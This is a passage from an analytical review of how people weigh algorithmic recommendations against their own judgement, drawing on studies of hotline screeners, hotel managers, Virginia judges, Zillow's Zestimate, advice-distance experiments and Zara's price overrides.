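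Screeners also did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30 percent of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score alone, those two shares would have been about the same. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share at every displayed score, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

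Screeners didn't treat the label as decisive either. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried it, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They also seem to have had good reasons to depart from low scores. In the 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a case or provided services after more than half of the investigations in which the score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

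De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch a machine's errors. The results count against blanket over-reliance, but the screeners may not have noticed any errors. They had heard the call or read its details, and they could open the same records that the tool should have used. The correct score summarises those records, so a screener who relied on her own reading would tend to agree with the correct score, even if she didn't know that the displayed one was wrong. The tool showed no inputs or explanation that could have revealed the fault. The screeners had learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

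Some of the agreement with the correct scores may also be an artefact. The recalculated inputs differ from the live ones partly because the recorded facts changed as cases developed, for example when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator. Investigations turn up such facts, so the decision to investigate may itself have raised some of the recalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

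If the displayed score made no difference to the high-risk reports, it is hard to see how displaying scores could have raised their rate of investigation by 13 points. The launch may have led screeners to study the records more closely in every case, or the reports with faulty scores may have differed from the others in ways that hid the effect.

The evidence is also weaker for scores that were too high. Below the top range, screeners investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports correctly given the same score. Someone judging only the case should have investigated the inflated ones less often. The screeners may have relied too much on some inflated scores, or most of the errors may have been too small to matter.

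### Hotel managers and the cost of changing a price

Unlike a call screener, who must decide on every report, a hotel manager can do nothing and leave yesterday's price in place. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nearly six million daily observations from nine hotels, with about 60,000 bookings over some 14 months. The hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and paid a revenue-management company for price recommendations. When a manager logged in, she saw the current and recommended prices for each room and arrival date. She could accept recommendations with one click, but to set a different price she had to open other screens and type it in.

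The main analysis covers about two million observations in which the price had last been equal to the recommendation. The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, and the manager changed the price about once in 35 days. On any day, the chance of a price change was under 1 percent if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last one, and over 11 percent if it had moved by more than a tenth. When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time if it had moved by more than a tenth. (In the full data, which include prices that had already drifted away from the recommendation, the average copy rate was 67 percent.)

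Managers therefore had a weight near 0 on most days, and a weight of 1 on most of the days when they acted. The GPs in the cancer-risk experiment were also often all-or-nothing, but they had to retype an answer to keep it, whereas hotel managers keep a price by doing nothing.

Garcia and colleagues explain the pattern by the value of the manager's time. Suppose a wrong price costs a hotel €1 for every squared percentage point of error, and reviewing a price takes €20 worth of the manager's time. If the best price has risen by 4 percent, keeping the old one costs €16 (4²), which is less than the review, so she keeps it. If it has risen by 8 percent, keeping the old price costs €64, so she changes it.

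The company that designs the algorithm doesn't bear the €20 and advertises its clients' revenue gains, so it would like the manager to act on the 4 percent as well. One way is to recommend 5 percent. If she believes that number, she thinks inaction would cost €25, so she clicks. The price ends up one point too high, which costs €1 instead of €16. But the same exaggeration turns a true 8 percent into 10. She would have acted on the 8 anyway, so copying the 10 costs an unnecessary €4. The designer gains by exaggerating until the extra losses on large changes offset the benefit of prompting small ones.

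Managers come to expect inflated recommendations. One who knows that they are inflated by a quarter reads a 5 as a 4 and leaves the price alone, so the exaggeration no longer affects her decision. But the designer can't gain by quietly returning to honest numbers, because the manager would read an honest 4 as 3.2 and act even less often, so both are stuck with the inflation. When a recommendation is large enough that she does act, she may copy it even though she knows it is too high, because working out a better price takes longer.

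In the full model, the best percentage change in price since the last update is

p* = x + y + z

Only the algorithm has the information x. The manager learns y when she pays attention to the price (for example, she remembers that the hotel's chef is on leave), and z only after more thought. The recommendation is r = x/λ, where a λ below 1 means exaggeration. She undoes the exaggeration in her head, so that she expects x to be λr, and then has three options:

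| Option | Cost in time | Expected loss from the wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price | none | (λr)² + σ_y² + σ_z² |
| Pay attention, then copy r | c₁ | (r − λr − y)² + σ_z² |
| Pay attention, think further, and set her own price | c₁ + c₂ | 0 |

Here σ_y² and σ_z² are the variances of y and z, and the costs c₁ and c₂ both increase as she gets busier. This explains why managers copy large recommendations more often than small ones. Only a manager with time to spare responds to a small recommendation, and she may also have time to work out her own price. Even a busy manager responds to a large one, and she takes the one-click option.

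When managers set a price by hand, they moved it by about 0.72 percent for each 1 percent change in the recommendation. If they were only correcting for exaggeration, the recommendations would have to be inflated by a factor of 1/0.72, or about 1.39. But managers are most likely to set a price by hand when their own information contradicts the recommendation, which lowers the 0.72 figure. Allowing for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.2 for the nine hotels together.

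They had no access to the algorithm and couldn't observe the best price, so they inferred this exaggeration from the managers' behaviour. A manager who started from the standing price and adjusted too little, as in Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring, could also produce a figure of 0.72. The case for exaggeration therefore depends on how well the whole model fits, including the copying of large changes.

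Garcia and colleagues estimated that letting the algorithm set prices would remove 4 to 36 percent of the mispricing losses that each of nine hotels would have if it never changed its prices. These percentages are not increases in profit. If those losses were €10,000 at the hotel with the most to gain, the existing arrangement would reduce them to about €9,680, and full delegation would reduce them to about €6,430. For the same starting losses at the hotel with the least to gain, the figures are €9,910 and €9,610. About 80 percent of the benefit of delegation comes from changing prices more often, and the rest is split between honest recommendations and the manager's saved time.

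The model is built so that the share of losses an honest automatic system removes equals x's share of the variance in the best price. The estimates overstate the gain from delegation if they understate what managers know. Managers in this model leave prices alone because their time is worth more to them than most single price changes, not because they are irrational or dislike algorithms. Workload also affected how often managers at Zara followed price recommendations.

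### Judges and a tick in a box

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. It applied only to those who had no violent record and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a tick appeared on the cover sheet beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation, another penalty without custody, or a short jail term in place of prison, depending on the usual sentence. The score was on a later page.

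Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff. Someone one point above it is much like someone one point below it, but only the second gets the tick. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. (Most cases end in plea agreements, so prosecutors as well as judges shape these sentences.)

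The tick thus had a real but limited effect. Judges diverted 44 percent of the defendants who had it and 16 percent of those who didn't. The score's influence also faded. The gap in sentence length at the cutoff was widest in the first two years, and the share of recommended defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later. Perhaps the tool's novelty had worn off by 2017, or perhaps judges had decided that it wasn't much use.

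Age accounts for some of the departures. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous prison or jail terms. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac don't regard this as a forecasting mistake, since courts have long treated young people as less culpable. They estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 percentage points.

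Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants without the tick, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones with similar scores and guideline sentences. Stevenson and Doleac also built a separate risk measure to test whether judges departed from the score because they spotted risks it missed, and found no sign of this. On the hotline, by contrast, the screeners' departures were consistent with the corrected scores.

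After the tool was introduced, the overall incarceration rate and average sentence for these offenders did not change noticeably, and there was no robust fall in reoffending. Judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, although the tool recommended only leniency. A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, but sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after its introduction. In both cases, judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a recommendation to do the opposite. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gives a judge some cover if a released offender commits another crime.

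These figures come from the 2019 draft. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) still find that discretion greatly limited the tool's effect, and they detect no gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

### Automated house valuations

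Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated estimate of what a home would sell for, called the Zestimate. Anyone can look it up, so a seller sees it before choosing an asking price, and buyers see it beside that price. Estate agents usually help set the asking price, so how closely that price follows the Zestimate reflects both lay and professional judgement.

Zillow changed the formula for its home value estimate, the Zestimate, three times in 2019. Such a change can raise the estimate for homes with certain features overnight, even though the homes themselves haven't changed. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used these changes to isolate the effect of the estimate on prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. A Zestimate 1 percent higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.73 percent. The effect was 0.58 percent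 among only homes listed within about a month of a formula change, which makes it less likely that changing tastes explain the result. If a home's Zestimate and asking price are both around $300,000, raising the Zestimate by $10,000 would add about $5,800 to $7,300 to the asking price.

This is a larger anchoring effect than the 41 percent that Northcraft and Neale measured among estate agents. But sellers have good reason to pay attention to the Zestimate even if they think it is wrong, because buyers may believe it.

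Buyers do seem to respond, though the evidence is thinner. Among 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1 percent higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.08 percent at a given asking price. For a $300,000 home, an extra $10,000 on the estimate would add about $800 to the sale price, excluding any increase due to a higher asking price. The effect was smaller and statistically weaker when Fu and colleagues left out one of the formula changes. Yu (2020) studied 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019 and also found that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the Zestimate.

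Zillow uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates, so an error could in principle reinforce itself. An estimate that is too high raises the asking price, which then seems to confirm the estimate. Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 comparable homes and raised all of Zillow's estimates by 20 percent on average. Prices returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks, because people pass on only part of an error at each step and Zillow's averaging over many homes reduces what remains. Real prices behaved similarly in 2020, when local disturbances from the start of the pandemic faded within a few months.

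Even errors that fade can hurt people who sell in the meantime. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (2025) notes that the Zestimate tends to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. If sellers everywhere follow it equally closely, those in poor neighbourhoods will make larger pricing errors.

### Where people follow the number and where they ignore it

| Setting | How closely people followed | What it took to depart | What else they considered |
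|---|---|---|---|
| Child-abuse hotline | Investigated 66% of reports with the mandatory label | A supervisor's approval | The call and the family's records |
| Hotel pricing | Copied in 84% of price changes, but rarely changed a price | Nothing to keep the old price, extra work to set a new one | Local knowledge |
| Virginia sentencing | Diverted 44% of those recommended | Nothing, since the usual sentence was also acceptable | Culpability, especially of the young |
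| House sales | Raised asking prices by about 0.6 to 0.7% for each 1% | Nothing | The home itself and what buyers would think |

Effort explains much of the pattern. Hotel managers mostly chose whichever option took the least work, which was at first keeping the old price and later copying the new one. Virginia judges could impose the usual sentence on a defendant recommended for diversion and still be within the guidelines, but they had to give written reasons for diverting a defendant without that recommendation. On the hotline, departing from the mandatory label took extra effort, but screeners still closed a third of the reports that carried it.

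It also matters whether the number measures what the person has to decide. A Zestimate gives a seller the price they need, but a risk score gives a judge only one of several considerations. The same is true on the hotline, where De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff must also consider recent investigations and available resources. A judge or hotline worker can therefore accept a score as accurate and still decide against what it seems to recommend.

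Low adherence is poor evidence of distrust. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the sentencing risk tool the state introduced in 2020, and argues that individual judges' distrust of such tools cannot explain this. Judges setting bail also differ widely in how often they comply with risk tools. Long use doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Virginia's judges used their tool less over the years, while the hotels in the pricing study had substantial experience with theirs and still copied its recommendations most of the time when they acted.

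The percentages in the table aren't on a common scale, and one can't convert them into weights of advice without initial estimates. The settings also differ in several ways at once. Comparisons within one line of work are safer. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment. Without one, a judge may agree with the recommendation but have nowhere to send the defendant.

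## Why should the deviation depend on the size of the recommended value?

Deviations vary with the size of a recommendation mostly because large and small recommendations lie at different distances from the estimates people would have made on their own. Someone who sees a score of 80 may end up further from it than someone who sees 50, even if both treat the model's number the same way. It therefore helps to separate the size of the recommendation, R, from its distance from the initial estimate, I. A score of 90 is large, but it is only 2 points away from the estimate of a doctor who had already put the risk at 88.

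The final judgement is a weighted average of the two numbers, F = (1 − w)I + wR. Subtracting R from both sides gives

F − R = (1 − w)(I − R)

The deviation is the part of the gap that remains after the person adjusts their estimate. If the GP starts at 40, sees 70 and moves halfway, she ends 15 points below the score. If she starts at 10, sees 40 and again moves halfway, she also ends 15 points below it, although the score is 30 points smaller. The size of R can affect the deviation only if the gap changes with R, or if people give large and small recommendations different weights.

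### Own estimates that are less extreme than the model's

Suppose that people's initial estimates rise with the model's scores, but less steeply:

I = a + bR, with b below 1

Putting this into the formula for the deviation gives

F − R = (1 − w)(a − (1 − b)R)

The table uses a = 30, b = 0.4 and w = 0.5.

| Recommendation | Initial estimate | Final judgement | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 29 | +9 |
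| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 62 | 71 | −9 |

These people raise low scores and lower high ones, but in every row they move exactly halfway to their own estimate. They leave a score of 50 unchanged because they would have said 50 anyway. They lower scores above 50 by 0.3 points for each point over 50.

A value of b below 1 can arise simply because people's estimates and the model's scores are imperfectly correlated, so it doesn't mean that people are timid. Suppose a doctor's estimates and the model's scores both average 50 and are equally spread out, but have a correlation of 0.4. Then her average estimate for files with a score of R is 30 + 0.4R, as in the table. Some files score 80 partly because of a quirk of the model that she doesn't share, so her estimates for those files are lower on average. Likewise, the model's scores average 62 for the files to which she gives 80.

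Whether a clinician should take 9 points off a score of 80 depends on how many patients with that score turn out to have the disease. The model is well calibrated if about 80 in 100 of them do, and if the rate of disease matches the score at every other score too. A clinician who combined a well-calibrated score with her own knowledge as well as possible would still depart from it in individual cases, but her departures would average zero at each score. Lowering scores of 80 by an average of 9 points would therefore be a mistake if the model were well calibrated, but right if only 71 in 100 of those patients had the disease.

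### Errors that grow with the value

With prices and sales forecasts, people tend to err by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Suppose someone's own estimates typically differ from the recommendation by 20 percent, and w is again 0.5. If the recommended price is 100, her initial estimate is 80 or 120 and her final estimate is 90 or 110, a deviation of 10. If the recommended price is 1,000, the deviation is 100, which is ten times as large but still 10 percent of the recommendation.

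In both this pattern and the previous one, the absolute deviation grows as R rises above the middle of the range, so distinguishing them requires looking at the sign of the deviation. People whose estimates are less extreme than the model's mostly lower large recommendations, while people whose errors are proportional raise them as often as they lower them, and their percentage deviation stays constant as R rises. The distinction matters for company price records such as Zara's.

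Two experiments on apartment prices come close to testing the proportional pattern. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most participants saw a simple statistical model's prediction before giving their own. In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked with the real prices. In the second, another 750 saw the same apartments with all prices divided by ten, to rule out the possibility that New York's unusual prices had confused people.

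At real prices, the average absolute deviation was between $144,000 and $164,000, depending on how the researchers presented the model. At the reduced prices, it was between $14,000 and $16,000. In both experiments, that is about 12 or 13 percent of the average selling price, so the deviations shrank almost exactly in proportion to the prices.

This shows that people adapt to the general price level, but not that, within one neighbourhood, they depart twice as far from a prediction of $2 million as from one of $1 million. The answer scale presumably shrank tenfold as well, so participants could have produced the result by moving a marker the same distance along the screen.

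### The ends of the scale

Many scores have a lowest and a highest possible value, and these limits alone can make the deviation depend on R. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and people's own estimates are 20 points above the score half the time and 20 points below it the other half. If the score is 50, they start at 30 or 70, move halfway toward the score, and end at 40 or 60. The average deviation is zero and the average absolute deviation is 10.

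At a score of 95, they start at 75 or 100, because the scale doesn't go up to 115. After moving halfway, they are 10 below the score or 2.5 above it. The average deviation is now −3.75, as if they distrusted high scores, while the average absolute deviation has fallen to 6.25. At a score of 5, the average deviation is +3.75 and the average absolute deviation is again 6.25. So on a bounded scale, people can seem to pull extreme scores towards the middle while also following them more closely.

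### Why a negative slope proves little

Suppose an analyst plots F − R against R, using a hospital's risk scores (R) and its doctors' final estimates (F), and finds that the line slopes downwards. Because R is on both axes, the slope of F − R on R is the slope of F on R minus 1. It is therefore negative whenever final estimates rise by less than one point for each point of the score, so a downward slope doesn't by itself show that the doctors are reacting against high scores.

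The deviation can depend on the recommended value even if nobody reads the score. With the numbers from the table above, doctors who ignore the score give a final judgement of 30 + 0.4R, the same as they would have given without it, so the slope of their deviation on R is −0.6. If they move halfway to the score, the slope is −0.3, and if they copy it, the slope is 0. Of these three cases, the line is steepest when the score has no effect. If the doctors' own estimates were unrelated to the scores, the slope for those who ignore the score would be −1.

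When the hotel managers set a price by hand, they moved it by 0.72 percent for each 1 percent change in the recommendation, so the deviation had a slope of −0.28. One explanation is that the recommendations were exaggerated, but the slope would be the same if managers started from their own, less extreme view of the right change and moved halfway toward the recommendation.

Randomly changing the score, as in the COMPAS experiments, solves the problem because people's own views are then the same on average whichever score they see. Zillow's changes to its formula served much the same purpose outside the laboratory.

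Randomly changing a recommendation doesn't by itself separate the effect of its size from the effect of its distance from the doctor's own estimate. For a doctor who would have said 40, a score of 75 is both larger than a score of 65 and further from her estimate. The score equals her estimate plus the gap between them, so an experimenter can't vary it while holding both constant. An experimenter could instead take low-risk and high-risk files, randomly raise or lower every score by the same few points, and compare how much weight doctors give the scores in each group. But doctors might find one kind of file harder to judge, which could also affect the weight they give the scores.

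### Does the weight change with distance?

So far w has been the same for every recommendation. If people give distant recommendations less weight, their deviations will grow faster than the gap does.

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv tested this in an experiment reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004). Forty-eight students estimated the dates of 24 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then saw another student's estimate for each. A computer chose these estimates so that a third were near the participant's own answer, a third further away and a third far off, with average distances of 24, 50 and 94 years. The half of the participants whose first answers were more accurate gave the advice less weight as it got further away, with weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less accurate half showed no such decline, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49.

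In another experiment, with 76 participants, the computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the participant's own answer or subtracting a fixed number from it. This time the weight fell with distance in both halves. The table shows the average distances and weights, together with the movement and remaining deviation they imply for the more accurate half.

| Advice distance (years) | Weight, less accurate half | Weight, more accurate half | Movement, more accurate half | Remaining deviation, more accurate half |
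|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| 42.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 12.0 | 30.7 |
| 72.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 16.6 | 55.7 |

The deviation grows by 43.5 years from the first row to the last, but the lower weight on distant advice explains little of that increase. If these participants had kept a weight of 0.31 throughout, their deviation from the most distant advice would still have been about 50 years, only 6 less than it was. They also moved three times as far for the most distant advice as for the nearest, so they were not dismissing it.

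Even Yaniv's nearest category of advice was fairly far from participants' own estimates, at 18 or 24 years on average. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argued that three broad categories could hide what happens at small distances. They ran six experiments with 344 participants in all, mostly students, who estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in food or dates in German history. In most of the experiments, a computer set the advice 5 to 75 percent away from the participant's own estimate (up to 150 percent in later experiments), in steps of 5 percentage points. Participants believed the advice came from other people.

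The weight was low for very near advice, rose steeply, and then levelled off or fell slightly. In the pooled data, it peaked at a distance of about 64 percent. The fitted curve rose by about 0.16 between 5 and 64 percent and fell by only about 0.05 between 64 and 150 percent. The rise appeared in all six experiments, but the fall was statistically significant in three, and it was not statistically significant in a test on the pooled data for the larger distances (p = 0.125).

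Advice close to people's own estimates got a low average weight mainly because many people didn't react to it. In the first experiment, participants kept their original estimate about 80 percent of the time when the advice was closest to it. In a later experiment, this share levelled off at around 20 percent for more distant advice from a supposedly good adviser, and at almost twice that for a poor one. If everyone who adjusts moves halfway to the advice, the mean weight is 0.1 when 80 percent of people keep their estimate and 0.4 when only 20 percent do.

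People may still have used advice that was close to their own answer, even if they didn't change that answer. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the advice. Their confidence rose most when the advice was close to their answer, and the gain disappeared once the advice was more than 35 or 40 percent away. A weight of 0 can therefore mean that someone took the advice as confirmation.

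### Two explanations of the distance effect

Based on research on attitudes, Yaniv expected people to give less weight to advice far from their own estimates. According to social judgment theory, which dates from the early 1960s, people change their attitudes most when a message differs moderately from their own view. They see a slightly different message as almost the same as their view, and they reject an extreme one. Applied to numbers, the theory predicts that people adjust their estimates more as the advice gets further away, up to a point, and then adjust them less.

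Schultze and colleagues proposed a simpler stimulus-response model. They treat the gap as a stimulus, like the brightness of a light, and the change of mind as the response. A bigger gap produces a bigger change. Each additional point of gap may move people less than the one before, but the total movement never shrinks.

Both theories can predict that the weight falls as the advice gets farther away, so a falling weight alone doesn't show which is right. Suppose both predict that a person moves 25 points toward advice that is 100 points away, a weight of 0.25. Under social judgment theory, the weight might fall in a straight line to 0.125 at 150 points, so she would move only about 19 points. Under the stimulus-response model, if movement grows with the square root of the gap, she would move about 31 points, and the weight would still fall to about 0.2.

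In all six experiments, participants changed their estimates more when the advice was further away from them. The pooled curve implies a change of roughly 20 percent when the advice was 64 percent away, and roughly 40 percent when it was 150 percent away. In the last experiment, with 98 participants, the increase slowed at larger distances but didn't reverse. This favours the stimulus-response model, though a reversal might appear beyond 150 percent.

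To explain why so many people ignored near advice, Schultze and colleagues added a threshold to the model. Each estimate has a "region of practical equivalence" around it, and a person who sees a number inside that region doesn't adjust. The region may partly reflect rounding. Someone who thinks in steps of 50 kilometres can't easily move from 800 to 810, a quarter of the way to advice of 840. But participants were about as likely to keep their answers after the nearest advice when they estimated years, where rounding is probably less common, as when they estimated distances.

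The experiments are less informative about the size of the recommendation, R, because the researchers set its distance from the participant's own estimate, and the size of R followed from that. In three of the six experiments, all advice more than 75 percent away was also above the participant's estimate, since advice 120 percent below it, for example, would have been a negative number of kilometres or calories. If people gave this very distant advice slightly less weight, they could have been reacting to its distance, its size or its upward direction.

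### When it is reasonable to discount distant advice

Giving advice less weight the further it is from one's own opinion can be a rational response to not knowing how good the adviser is, even though it may look like stubbornness. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010) showed this mathematically in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is*. Their key assumption is that a person knows more about her own competence than about the adviser's.

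A small calculation shows why. Suppose a woman knows that her own estimates have a typical error of 10. The adviser's typical error is either 10 or 20, and before seeing the advice she thinks the two equally likely. If she knew that it was 10, the best weight would be 0.5. If she knew that it was 20, the best weight would be 0.2. An accurate adviser will rarely be 40 points away from her, while an inaccurate one will be fairly often, so a large gap makes her think that the adviser is probably inaccurate. With normally distributed, independent errors and nothing else to go on, her best responses are these:

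| Advice distance | Chance that the adviser is the accurate kind | Best weight | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 46% | 0.34 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 13% | 0.24 | 9.5 |

The weight falls while the movement keeps growing, much as in the experiments at larger distances. If she were just as unsure of her own accuracy as of the adviser's, she could infer from a large gap that somebody was wrong, but not who, so the best weight would stay at 0.5 at every distance. This may be why the less accurate half in Yaniv's experiment with real advice did not discount distant answers. If they knew that they knew little about history, they had no reason to assume that the other student was the one who was wrong.

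The calculation doesn't explain why people ignore advice close to their own estimate, which gets the highest weight in the table. Effort is a better explanation, because adjusting for a small gap would improve accuracy only a little. Hotel managers similarly left a price alone because a small change wasn't worth their time.

The argument is weaker for a well-documented model. If a doctor knows from a validation study how accurate a calculator is, one surprising score should hardly change her opinion of it. She might still reasonably give that score less weight if the surprise makes her suspect that the calculator is missing some unusual fact about this patient.

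### Tests with numbers from algorithms

In the distance experiments, participants thought the advice came from other people. Fewer experiments have tested advice from algorithms, and even fewer have isolated the size of R. The apartment experiments, in which the whole price level changed, may come closest.

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told one group that the predictions came from a human expert and the others that they came from a model. About 1,000 people estimated the prices of twelve apartments, then saw the predictions and revised their estimates. Neither the deviation nor the weight of advice differed significantly between the expert's predictions and those of a model whose workings participants couldn't see. This gives some reason to apply the older distance results to algorithms, at least once people have seen several predictions. But the researchers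 compared average weights between groups and didn't test whether the weights changed with distance.

More recent work with algorithms fits the rising part of the curve that Schultze and colleagues found. Both the city-game players and the British GPs moved a larger share of the way to the recommendation when the gap was large than when it was small. In the age experiment, people moved further when the AI contradicted a firm view than when it contradicted a hesitant one. But none of these studies assigned the distance at random, so people may have been further from the recommendation in the cases where they knew least.

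People can also learn a model well enough to change their initial estimates. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, participants estimated a price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. Some of them could see the workings of a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Their initial estimates became closer to predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned the model's rule of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

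In the earlier formula, b had moved towards 1, which shrinks the deviation at every size of R even if the weight stays the same. The same shift may occur in professionals who use a tool for years. To prevent it in the main experiment, the researchers collected all twelve initial estimates before they mentioned a model.

### Large recommendations that are wrong

The apartment experiments also included recommendations that were too high. For ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, people with a model had average errors between $232,000 and $248,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one. Those with a model would have done even better by copying it. The two apartments that followed these ten had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model overpriced them because it added the full amount for every bathroom.

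Participants priced these two apartments below the model's predictions, but not far enough below. Their prices were still higher than those of people who had seen no prediction, which the researchers attributed to anchoring. One of the apartments had a real selling price, and people without a model came closer to it. So people with a model deviated too much from good predictions and too little from bad ones.

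For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The average answer was $1.48 million among those who saw the two-fact formula, compared with $1.25 million among those who knew only that the model used eight facts. This difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone had first priced the apartments on their own.

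The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, with 800 participants, some saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They departed further from the model's price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

The overpriced apartment also shows that the size of a recommendation is a poor guide to whether to depart from it. That apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the two-fact formula gives the same price to an apartment with one bathroom and 1,426 square feet.

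## How does the size of overrides vary in company records?

A manager who reviews a recommended price decides whether to change it and, if so, by how much. Many companies record both the recommended and the final price, which reveals both decisions, but the average deviation across all prices doesn't separate them. Suppose managers in one region override 20 percent of recommended prices, by an average of 30 percent, while those in another region override 60 percent, by an average of 10 percent. The average absolute deviation across all prices is 6 percent in both regions.

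Most of the records come from retailers and manufacturers that used conventional forecasting or optimisation software, and several are more than ten years old. They show how often people overrode the software and in which direction, but are less informative about whether people depart further from large recommendations than from small ones.

### Two decisions in one record

Leaving out the prices that managers didn't change doesn't solve the problem, because managers choose which recommendations to override. Suppose a manager's preferred prices differ from four recommendations by 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. In a quiet week she overrides whenever the difference is above 8 percent, so she changes three prices by an average of 23 percent. In a busy week she overrides only when it is above 15 percent, so she changes two prices by an average of 30 percent. Her average override is larger in the busy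 week, even though she disagrees with the software by the same amount in both.

The economist James Heckman published a correction for this kind of selection in 1979. It starts with a probit model, which estimates the probability of an override from features of the case, such as the amount of stock left:

P(override) = Φ(g)

Here g is a weighted sum of the features, and Φ converts it into a probability using the normal distribution. A linear regression, fitted only to the overrides, then explains their size:

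size = bx + c × φ(g)/Φ(g) + error

Here x contains the features, and φ is the height of the normal curve at g. The ratio φ(g)/Φ(g), known as the inverse Mills ratio, is high when an override was unlikely and close to zero when it was almost certain. If a manager overrides a recommendation she would normally accept, she probably has a reason that isn't in the data, and that reason may also make the override larger. The coefficient c accounts for this, so b describes how the features relate to the size of the disagreement.

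The correction is most reliable when some feature, such as the number of clicks an override takes, affects whether people override the model's number but not how far they move it. Without such a feature, the correction depends on assuming that the unrecorded reasons follow a normal distribution.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, applied this method to the Spanish fashion chain Zara. Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks, during which one manager per country marks prices down, usually every week. Before Zara had pricing software, managers cut a price if the remaining stock would outlast the sale at the current rate of sales. They also cut prices to merge categories of clothes. Under Zara's rules, categories that reached the same price had to stay together, so each merger left the manager with one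 fewer price to set.

The new software forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes went unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara then introduced it gradually in other countries until 2012. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the software but could override it, while franchise managers could set prices as they liked. Zara tied managers' incentive pay to revenue and expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

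The records cover seven sales campaigns from winter 2010 to winter 2013, with 374,366 observations of women's clothing in up to 84 countries. For their analysis of override size, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used only the winter 2010 campaign, before Zara changed what managers saw on the screen. That left about 22,000 pricing decisions in 56 countries. They defined the size of a deviation as

|final price − recommended price| / recommended price

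so a manager who changes a recommended €20 to €15 or to €25 deviates by 25 percent.

| Winter 2010 | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Average deviation, all prices | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| One more week of stock: probability of override | +0.91 points | +0.98 points |
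| One more week of stock: size of deviation | +1.25 points | +0.90 points |
| One more price to set: probability of override | +2.64 points | −1.50 points |
| One more price to set: size of deviation | +2.62 points | no significant change |

In own-store countries, one more week of stock was associated with a 2.3 percent higher probability of an override (0.91 percentage points on an average of 39 percent) and a 10.8 percent larger deviation (1.25 points on an average of 11.6). One more price to set within a product group was associated with a 6.8 percent higher probability of an override and a 22.6 percent larger deviation.

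The percentages for size look large partly because the average deviation of 11.6 percent includes a zero for every price the manager didn't override. Among overrides only, the average deviation was about 30 percent (11.6 / 0.39). As a share of that average, the increase for another week of stock is about 4 percent, and the increase for another price is about 9 percent.

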